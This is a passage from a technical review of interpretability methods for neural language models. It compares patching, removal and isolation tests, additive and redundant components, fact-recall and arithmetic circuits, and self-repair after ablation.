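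An insertion test leaves the rest of the corrupted run in place, and the rest may contribute much of the effect. Inserting an activation that represents Merkel into the Biden prompt may well restore "Germany", but only because the prompt is already about which country someone leads. In the two-of-three model, A passes the test if the corrupted input leaves B active, although A alone does not produce the answer. Passing the test therefore shows that A is sufficient to restore the behaviour given the rest of this run, not that A is sufficient alone.

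The inserted activation may also carry the results of earlier computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", inserting the neuron's clean output restores "Prize" even though the attention head that normally supplies "Nobel" is still corrupted, because the inserted output already reflects what that head did in the clean run. A successful insertion therefore does not show that the earlier parts of the circuit are unimportant.

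An insertion can also fail because something else in the run opposes it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied ESM2-8M, a small transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and when the first position was hidden, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences. The other six each consisted of one amino acid repeated many times, and the model predicted that amino acid instead. Jedryszek and Crook identified an attention head in layer 6 that raises the score of methionine. They took its activations from sequences where the model predicts methionine and inserted them into sequences of repeated amino acids, but the prediction never changed because the rest of the model favoured the repeated amino acid too strongly.

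### Isolation

In an isolation test, researchers choose a set of components to keep, replace the activations of all the others with baseline values, and check whether the behaviour still occurs. This comes closer to testing whether the kept components are sufficient on their own.

Jedryszek and Crook tried this with the layer-6 head and a head in layer 1. The model predicted methionine in 50 per cent of cases with only the layer-1 head in place, 5 per cent with only the layer-6 head, and 100 per cent with both. Adding up the two heads' separate outputs, without letting one head influence the other, gave only 15 per cent. The layer-1 head helps determine where the layer-6 head gets its information, so the two have to work in sequence. Removing the layer-6 head from the full model stopped the prediction in about 65 per cent of sequences, so most sequences need this head, even though it is almost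 never enough by itself.

"Alone" needs a qualification, because Jedryszek and Crook removed the other components only at the hidden position. The model still processed the rest of the sequence normally, including a marker at the start that the layer-6 head reads from. When they removed components at every position, the most common minimal set became the layer-6 attention and the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4. These MLPs had been just as important in the earlier test, but it had left them running at the positions where they mattered.

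An isolated set of components can also produce the behaviour too often. The full model never predicted methionine at the internal positions that Jedryszek and Crook tested, but the isolated circuit did so in 41 per cent of cases. Testing the circuit only at first positions would not have revealed this, and the small circuit would have seemed to account for the whole behaviour.

In language models, the result of an isolation test is often a matter of degree. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as a circuit for choosing the right name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the other 118 heads with those from a corrupted prompt, the margin fell by an average of 1.44, compared with 4.75 when they did the same to the 26 circuit heads.

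### What the tests find in AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda compare removal and insertion on an AND circuit and an OR circuit. In each, components A and B feed into a component C, and only C connects to the output. Researchers test one component at a time and record whether the answer changes. The last row of the table shows the same procedure on the two-of-three model, where C is an input like A and B, and a fourth component adds up the three.

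| Circuit | Removal finds | Insertion finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A, B and C | C |
| OR | C | A, B and C |
| Two-of-three | the summing component | the summing component |

Each test misses A and B in one of the two circuits, but running both tests finds every part of both circuits. (The paper's text on removal in the OR circuit says that only "denoising C" restores the output. This is apparently a slip, since removal is noising, and noising C breaks the output.) In the two-of-three model, A, B and C pass neither test, so researchers will overlook all three unless they also measure the margin.

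On the margin, the two tests are related by a simple identity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with the component's corrupted activation, and the corrupted run with its clean activation. The first effect below comes from noising and the second from denoising:

removal effect = margin(clean) − margin(clean, component corrupted)

insertion effect = margin(corrupted, component clean) − margin(corrupted)

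removal effect = insertion effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For feature A in the AND model, removal changes the margin by 6 and insertion by 0, so the interaction is +6. In the OR model it is −6. In the two-of-three model both tests give 2, so the interaction is zero. Different results from the two tests are therefore a sign that features work together or replace each other. When the effects of partial causes add up, both tests give the same result.

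In trained models, the agreement between the two tests ranges from almost complete to almost none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect in each test and computed the correlation between the two rankings. It was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the name task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In larger models, it was 0.15 for the name task (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for a number-comparison task (GPT-2 XL).

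Their mathematical analysis shows why the corrupted prompt matters so much. The interaction is small if the two inputs produce similar activations, and it disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the range between those activations. Researchers can therefore make the two tests agree by choosing very similar prompts, but they then test only the narrow difference between those prompts.

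### Patching moves a difference, removal a level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a preprint by a single author, gives an exact account of why patching and removal disagree. The account assumes that the features' contributions to the margin add up. Let αᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on input x, and let βᵢ be the amount that one unit of this strength adds to the margin. Then

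margin(x) = rest(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Take two inputs, a donor with a positive margin and a receiver with a negative one. Patching feature i replaces αᵢ(receiver) with αᵢ(donor), and removal replaces it with zero. Every other term stays as it was and cancels when we subtract the old margin from the new one:

change from patching = βᵢ · [αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)]

change from removal = −βᵢ · αᵢ(receiver)

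Removing a feature changes the margin by the feature's contribution on one input, while patching changes it by the difference between the feature's contributions on two inputs. A feature that contributes the same large amount on both inputs therefore has a large effect under removal but none under patching. If a feature is inactive on the receiver, removing it has no effect, but patching it may have a large one.

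Khemais constructs a case in which the tests lead to opposite conclusions. There are two features, each with β = 1, a strength of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and nothing else contributes.

| Run | Sum | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 + 1 | +2 |
| Receiver | −0.5 − 0.5 | −1 |
| Receiver, one feature patched | 1 − 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Receiver, one feature removed | 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either feature alone into the receiver reverses its answer. Removing either feature alone from the donor only lowers the margin from +2 to +1, so the donor's answer stays positive. Each feature is therefore sufficient for the positive answer, given the rest of the receiver's run, but not necessary for it, as in the OR model. The construction is not an example of a partial cause, because a partial cause is neither sufficient nor necessary.

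The same formulas show when a feature is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient if patching it in moves the receiver's margin by less than that margin's distance from zero, and not necessary if removing it lowers the donor's margin by less than the margin's full value. In the two-of-three model, the margin is 3 away from zero in both runs and each feature moves it by 2, so patching in or removing one feature doesn't change the margin's sign.

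Khemais removes the feature by editing the network's weights so that a component can no longer write in certain directions. This choice does not explain the disagreement, because Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing the weights gives exactly the same result as removing those directions from its activation during the run. On five small networks, the two procedures differed by less than 0.00001 in the margin, which is rounding error.

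Khemais also compared the tests in a small trained transformer. Each prompt gives three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and one more symbol. One marker means that this last symbol is the key to look up. The other means that it stands for a different key, under a fixed scrambling that the network has to undo. A search found a single place, the output of the first layer's MLP, where patching between the two kinds of prompt was enough to switch how the network treated the last symbol. Patching there from unscrambled prompts into scrambled ones flipped 85 per cent of the answers. After Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights, the network still answered 57 per cent of the scrambled prompts correctly. Nearly all its other answers were the ones it would give if it looked up the last symbol without unscrambling it.

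Khemais describes the site as sufficient under patching but far from necessary under removal. "Far from necessary" seems too strong, since the network stopped giving the right answer on 43 per cent of these prompts after the removal. In Pearl's terms, the site has a moderate probability of necessity. Patching also replaced the whole output of the MLP, while the weight edit removed only the few directions along which the two kinds of prompt differed most, so some of the gap between the results may reflect the smaller edit.

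The additive formula is only an approximation in a transformer, because removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais compared the formula's predictions with the edited networks' answers for 39 sets of removed components. The larger this interaction was, the worse the formula predicted the answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais initially saw a clean threshold below which the formula worked, but withdrew that claim when the threshold failed on new sets.

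### Swapping and deleting the same component

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) measures how swapping a component's output differs from deleting it, in GPT-2 small and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about twelve times as many parameters. Khemais cites the study as related evidence. Guo and colleagues gave the models factual prompts and changed one component's output at the last position, replacing it with its output on another prompt in one run and with zero in another. Both edits start from the model's normal run, so the study compares two baselines for removal and does not test insertion into a run that lacks the behaviour.

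In one example, GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th place among the possible next tokens. They then measured each edit over 500 pairs of prompts by the index

mean of (margin before − margin after)² / (2 × variance of the margin)

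For the first MLP, this index was 2.31 times as large for swapping as for zeroing. The first MLP ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers in their analysis, but ninth by the effect of zeroing, and 11th and 13th by two other standard measures.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the first MLP carries content, so supplying the wrong content does more harm than supplying none. To find out which content it carries, they varied what the donor prompts had in common with the original prompts. The index was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed. It fell to 0.081 when the donor shared the relation (for example, both prompts asked about citizenship), but only to 0.172 when it shared the subject. The first MLP therefore seems to carry mainly information about the kind of fact the prompt asks for. The attention heads of layer 9 showed the reverse, with the index falling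 from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same.

The ratio of 2.31 is less striking than it looks, because swapping removes one value and adds another, which can make it up to twice as disruptive as zeroing even if the component does nothing unusual. Suppose a component's contribution to the margin has mean μ and variance σ² across prompts, contributions add up, and the donor is unrelated to the original prompt. Swapping then changes the margin by 2σ² in mean square, and zeroing changes it by σ² + μ². The results for different kinds of donor are better evidence, and so is an isolation test. When Guo and colleagues kept only the first MLP and the layer-9 attention and set the other 22 layers' outputs to zero, the model retained 78.5 per cent of its margin. It retained 26.4 per cent when they kept only the two components ranked highest by zeroing.

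Whether swapping or zeroing did more harm also depended on the task. On the name task, by contrast, zeroing the first MLP did more harm than swapping it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading component for factual prompts was the first layer's attention instead of its MLP. A list of "important" components from one test therefore depends on the task and baseline as much as on the network.

### Results that mislead

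A removal test can mislead if the baseline lies outside the feature's normal range. Suppose the strength of a feature, α, always lies between 4 and 6, and the margin is α − 3. The margin is then always positive, so the network gives the same answer on every input. Setting α to zero gives a margin of −3, which makes the feature appear necessary, even though no value the network produces would change the answer. Replacing α with its value from any other input gives a margin of at least +1. Guo and colleagues treat an index above 1 as a warning that an edit has pushed the network into an abnormal state, because the index could not exceed 1 under ideal conditions. This check catches only extreme cases. Removal tests can also understate a feature's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for what is missing.

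The equivalent problem with steering is using a strength that the network never produces. Researchers can check for this by finding the smallest strength that produces the behaviour and comparing it with the strengths that occur on ordinary inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list edits of the same size in other directions as a useful control, because a large edit in almost any direction may disturb the output.

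Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if adding a direction makes a model more polite, researchers have found a way to control politeness but haven't shown that the model uses this direction when it is polite without their intervention. The direction may mix several concepts, or it may work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

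Makelov, Lange and Nanda described such a shortcut in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). In Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary, the misleading direction combines one part that varies with the concept but has no connection to the output and another that can affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction transfers a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer through a route the network had not been using.

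Suppose a network has three activations, x, y and z. Both x and z are +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and y is always 0 on the inputs being studied. The margin is z + 3y, so the network uses z, ignores x, and would respond to y if y were ever active. A researcher looks only at x and y and tests the diagonal direction, along which both change equally.

On an input without the concept, the pair (x, y) is (−1, 0), and on an input with it the pair is (1, 0). The two pairs differ by (1, 1) along the diagonal. Patching adds this difference to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1), which activates y and raises the margin from −1 to −1 + 3 = +2. Deleting the diagonal part of (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the margin falls from +1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The diagonal direction therefore passes both the insertion test and the removal test, although it plays no part in the network's normal computation.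 Patching x alone or y alone has no effect, which shows that the diagonal result is misleading.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy example is clear only because we know that x, y and z are the right units for describing the network. In a trained model researchers usually don't know this, and almost any useful direction will contain some part that later layers ignore. Both sides can accept that a dormant route could produce a positive result, so the dispute is about how often this happens and how to recognise it.

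### Can patching establish necessity?

Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. One of their main examples is patching a set of components, which they say shows at most that the set is sufficient to change the behaviour. They write that "necessity requires L3 evidence".

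L3 refers to the top level of a hierarchy of causal questions due to Pearl. The lowest level asks whether two things occur together. The middle level asks what happens on average when someone intervenes. The top level asks what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues place patching on the middle level, because it measures an average change over a set of prompts. They place necessity on the top level, and write it as a condition on a single input x₀:

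output on x₀ with the components set to zero ≠ output on x₀

Removing a feature can have an average effect of zero even when some individual responses depend on it. Suppose removal turns refusals into compliance on 10 per cent of prompts, and compliance into refusals on another 10 per cent. The average rate of refusal stays the same, although removal changes the response on a fifth of the prompts.

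As with PN and PS, researchers can compute both sides of this condition in a neural network. The scores are fixed for a given input and weights, apart from rounding, so researchers can run x₀ twice, once as normal and once with the components set to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, compute the clean, corrupted and mixed runs for each of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so they can report results for individual pairs as well as averages. If the model samples its words at random, researchers can compare the probabilities or repeat the run with the same random numbers.

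The claim that patching can't establish necessity is therefore too strong when the input, baseline and change are stated, because noising is a form of patching that tests exactly this kind of necessity. Joshi and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they recommend testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap. They also say that a counterfactual claim needs a model that specifies what stays fixed. In a removal test, the researcher specifies this by choosing which activations to overwrite and letting the rest recompute.

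Their argument is stronger against broader claims. Computing a counterfactual run for one prompt does not establish with certainty what would happen on the next prompt, and a different baseline may give a different answer on the same prompt. It also does not show that the components are the only ones that could produce the behaviour, or that the activation represents the concept researchers named it after. The diagonal direction in the example with x, y and z meets the formal condition for necessity on its input, and both runs can be computed, but the network does not use that direction to produce its answer.

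## Features whose effects add up

A transformer produces its answers much as the two-of-three model does, because its last step turns the residual stream, which is the sum of its components' outputs, into a score for each possible next token. If many components each add a modest part of the winning score, removing any one of them often doesn't change the answer, and none of them could produce it alone.

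### A component's direct contribution

Let c₁, c₂, … be the vectors that make up the residual stream at the last position, namely the token's original vector and the output of every head and MLP layer. The model first normalises their sum by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, s. It then scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the result with a vector that belongs to that token. Let d be the answer's vector minus the rival's. If we subtract the mean from each cᵢ beforehand, and ignore a constant that some models add after normalising, then

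margin = (c₁·d + c₂·d + …) / s

direct contribution of component i = cᵢ·d / s

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses a version that compares the answer's score with the average score of all tokens instead of the score of one rival token.

The direct contributions add up to the margin in the run where s was measured. They don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because the removal also changes s. Suppose there are two components, with cᵢ·d equal to 4 and 2, and s is 2. Their direct contributions are 2 and 1, so the margin is 3. If removing the first component lowers s to 1.6, the margin becomes 2/1.6 = 1.25, rather than the 1 that remains after subtracting its direct contribution. The model divides every token's score by the same s, so this final normalisation changes the size of a margin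 but not its sign.

The layers in between can cause larger errors. Each normalises the stream before using it, so removing an early component changes what later components add. Direct contributions leave out these indirect effects. The interaction that Khemais measured after removing attention heads is an error of this kind. Khemais also proves that, within a single layer, this interaction disappears if researchers remove only part of the MLP's output.

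Components whose contributions add up are not always partial causes. Chughtai and colleagues describe a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the margin if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For the number 12, the margin is +0.5, and removing either part lowers it to −0.5. Both parts are necessary for the correct answer, as in the AND model. Suppose we add a third part that has memorised the multiples of 6 and adds 1 for each of them. The margin for 12 rises to +1.5, which is enough for the network to answer correctly after losing any one of the three parts. No part is sufficient by itself, so all three are now partial causes.

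Training probably encourages this kind of surplus. Language models learn by reducing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right token. With only two candidate tokens, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A model can therefore reduce its loss by adding more contributors even when its answer is already right. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models may also use several contributors because combining several short computations is easier than carrying out one long one.

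### AND, OR and ADDER connections in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues looked for additive structure in GPT-2 small. They studied connections, each carrying one component's output to one later component. They found one circuit by noising connections and another by denoising them. They labelled a connection AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both.

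They used three tasks. The first was the name task with Mary and John, usually called indirect object identification. The second was a greater-than task, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The third was a syntactic agreement task, in which it should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They also used three search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep.

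To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections into the same receiver on the name task. They repeated this 30 times for each receiver and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They also compared the connected components with the functions earlier researchers had assigned to them.

| Label | Effect of removals | What the connections typically link |
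|---|---|---|
| AND | removing two does about as much as removing one | components with different functions |
| OR | removing one does little | components with the same function |
| ADDER | removing two does much more than removing one | components from shallow and deep layers |

In one AND gate, a head that continues repeated patterns (an induction head) needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and one that tracks the preceding token. In the OR gates, several induction heads sent input to the same later head and seemed interchangeable. The ADDER connections spanned the most layers and often involved MLPs. The model's final output was a sum over three heads that copy the right name.

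The labels and the removal results agree partly because of how the labels are defined. A connection is labelled OR only if noising does not detect it, so removing it alone was unlikely to have much effect. The effect of a second removal on AND and ADDER connections is better evidence, because the labels do not determine it.

Chen and colleagues then replaced whole gates with corrupted activations. Across the tasks and search methods, replacing ADDER gates changed the output most, while replacing AND or OR gates had smaller effects of similar size. This suggests that GPT-2 small relies heavily on sums, but it doesn't show that it relies heavily on partial causes. An ADDER gate can have a single sender under their definition, and a connection that passes both tests could be a bottleneck. The tests also measure whether the output changes by a large enough amount, not whether the answer changes.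 And since an ADDER connection has to show a clear effect from both starting points, the connections labelled ADDER may simply be the strong ones.

The OR connections matter when researchers want to remove a behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that deleting a circuit found with both tests did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone, which had missed some alternative routes. Testing the circuits in isolation would not have exposed the missing routes, because the noising circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the combined ones. Noising alone also gave less consistent circuits when they ran each search with 30 random seeds. For EdgePruning circuits with 5,000 connections on the name task, the average number of connections that differed between two results was about 510 higher with noising alone than with both tests.

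The proportions of the three labels depend heavily on the search method. ACDC found almost equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, EAP found few OR connections, and EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections. The proportions also depend on the sizes of the circuits. Chen and colleagues kept a noising circuit at 100 connections and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, it missed connections that belonged in both circuits, and these were mislabelled as AND. When it was too large, ADDER connections were mislabelled as OR.

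They therefore chose circuits of about equal size. But if two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of connections found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second, whatever the network is like, so this kind of comparison can't show whether AND or OR connections are more common.

### Recalling a fact

Chughtai and colleagues studied additive contributions in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They calculated the direct contributions of heads and MLP layers, and also split each head's contribution by the tokens the head took information from.

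They identified four groups of components. Subject heads draw mainly on the name of the subject and raise the scores of words related to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. Relation heads draw mainly on the words that state the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as the names of countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. At the last position, the MLP layers behave much like relation heads. "Italy" gets the highest total score because it is both related to the Colosseum and the name of a country.

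The lower-ranked tokens also fit this account. Among the tokens the researchers checked for the Colosseum prompt, "Albania", a country with no connection to the building, ranked second, and "Rome", which is connected to it but isn't a country, ranked third. Some subject heads supply the same fact whatever the prompt asks, so a head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country.

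A single component can combine two contributions, as one mixed head did on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The information it took from the relation words raised the score of "games" by 1.08 and that of "basketball" by 1.03. Adding the contribution from Jordan's name put "basketball" ahead, at 1.43 to 1.35 for "games".

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution while still passing its usual output to later layers, which kept those layers from compensating. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for four relations.

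| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays in the league called | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every group matters for at least some relations, but the loss doesn't measure how often the answer changed. For the sport prompts, the loss before any removal was 0.68, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 51 per cent for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' contribution lowers this to about 45 per cent, and removing the MLP layers' contribution lowers it to about 2 per cent. For this relation, the subject heads look like a partial cause, while the MLP layers are probably close to necessary.

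Chughtai and colleagues conclude that most of the four mechanisms could not do the task alone. Their conclusion is convincing for relation heads and MLP layers, because a component that raises the logit of every sport by a similar amount cannot single one out. The conclusion is less clear for subject heads. A head whose strongest output is "basketball" might be enough if nothing else competed with it, and direct contributions don't show what the model would do with only that head in place.

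Chughtai and colleagues found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the division was less clean in Pythia-6.9B. One of its relation heads raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it drew only on the relation words. When the researchers stopped those words from receiving information about the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. The two contributions still add up at the end, but they are not independent, because some information about the subject evidently reaches the relation words before the head uses them.

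Later work has largely kept the idea that several components contribute to a behaviour. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites additive mechanisms as a refinement of earlier accounts of factual recall. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several right answers and reports that most attention heads contribute moderately both to naming new answers and to avoiding repeats. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that four models recall facts that depend on the year through two routes, one through heads that draw on the subject and the other through MLPs in the upper layers. This finding does not establish that the effects of the two routes simply add.

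### Arithmetic from many weak rules

Arithmetic is a harder test, because a model could in principle use one exact procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late MLP layers raise the scores of possible answers. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concern remainders, particular digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one rule.

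A simplified version shows how such rules can single out the right answer, 158. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, and removing any one neuron produces a tie. If we add a fourth neuron for numbers in the 150s, the network still answers 158 after losing any one neuron except the one for the last digit, because 158 is the only number in the 150s that ends in 8. The other three neurons are partial causes, since none of them is necessary or sufficient alone.

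In the real model, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed a given rule by setting their activations to zero. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. A group of neurons that follows one rule therefore has a probability of necessity of roughly 0.3 on these prompts, though this varies widely between rules. The researchers say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons do not respond to every prompt their rule covers, and because other rules still support the right answer. The 0.3 figure may still overstate the importance of a single rule, because one neuron can follow several rules and removing it weakens them all.

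For each prompt, they also removed neurons drawn from all the rules that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly. The rules are therefore far more important together than most of them are separately.

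The model's mistakes are further evidence that the total matters. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was lower. The difference was small, so it can explain only part of the errors.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-70B, with similar results. The targeted removals had a stronger effect in Llama3-70B than in the other two, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to small models. More recent studies support parts of the account but do not extend it to larger models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides neurons in Llama 3 8B into circuits for different digit positions, including one neuron that responds when the result ends in 6. Naganna,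 Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested Llama-3-8B and two smaller models on sums written as equations, word problems and Python code.

Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. They then replaced all the other late-layer MLP neurons with their average activations, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, the model's score for the right answer stayed close to normal when they kept about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer. When they removed the shared neurons instead, performance fell rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

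They also took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplication errors. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

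Naganna and colleagues describe the shared neurons as necessary and sufficient for arithmetic in the late MLP layers. Their claim is compatible with the results for separate rules because it covers hundreds or thousands of neurons at once and assumes that the rest of the network has already supplied the numbers. A set of neurons can be necessary and sufficient together even if most of its members are only partial causes, as with the three features of the two-of-three model.

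## Redundant features and compensation after removal

When many features each add a small amount to the same sum, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer. The answer may also stay the same because of redundancy, where a second feature does the same job as the first, either alongside it or only after it is removed. Later components may change their outputs and partly compensate for the loss. Removing a feature then has little or no effect, even if that feature could have produced the behaviour by itself.

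### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller explains the two main kinds of redundancy with Suzy and Billy, the children who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle.

The OR model is a case of overdetermination, so removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal the effect of either. Mueller describes how this could happen in a network when two neurons each push a later unit close to its maximum value. The second neuron adds almost nothing to the first one's effect, so removing either one hardly changes the unit.

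The OR model becomes a case of preemption if A suppresses B whenever A is active. Removing B then has no effect, because B was contributing nothing, while removing A activates B. Mueller says that simple removal identifies A in such cases, but identifies B only if researchers remove A first. However, removing A alone identifies it only if B is an imperfect replacement. If A adds 6 to the margin and B would add 5, removing A lowers the margin from +3 to +2. If B would also add 6, removing either feature alone leaves the margin at +3, as in overdetermination.

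Researchers can tell the two cases apart by removing A while freezing B at its output from a normal run. The margin stays at +3 in the overdetermined network, where B remains active, but falls to −3 in the preempted network, where B remains inactive. Halpern's definition likewise holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

Preemption is also easier to search for than overdetermination. Once researchers have found A, they can remove it and look for components that have become important. An overdetermined network has no such starting point. More varied inputs can help when two features only happen to coincide. In Mueller's example, a neuron for geographical terms and another for political terms might both promote the names of countries on a narrow set of questions. Questions containing only one kind of term would separate them.

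### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example of compensation in GPT-2 small. In the name task with Mary and John, three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three does surprisingly little damage, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, then contribute more. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect again, the mean margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Unlike B in the preempted network, the backups were already contributing before the removal.

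In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token. The effects also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages a network to compensate for missing parts by randomly switching parts off during training.

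Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from the collection of text on which it was trained. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

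If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2 per cent of tokens to which each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal.

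Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete repair matters less when researchers only need to decide which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after losing a large fraction of their measured effect. The choice is less reliable for components near the cut-off, because different amounts of repair can change their ranking.

### What produces the compensation

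Some of the compensation comes from normalisation, which involves no learned backup at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Let S be the normalisation factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it. If no later head or MLP layer responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct contribution)

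Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than by −0.5. The 2 per cent change in the normalisation factor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M in three ways. The factor fell on 91 per cent of the tokens studied when they used the head's output on unrelated text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere in the paper they give 30 per cent as normalisation's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The final normalisation can make a removal look less harmful, but it can't change the sign of the margin.

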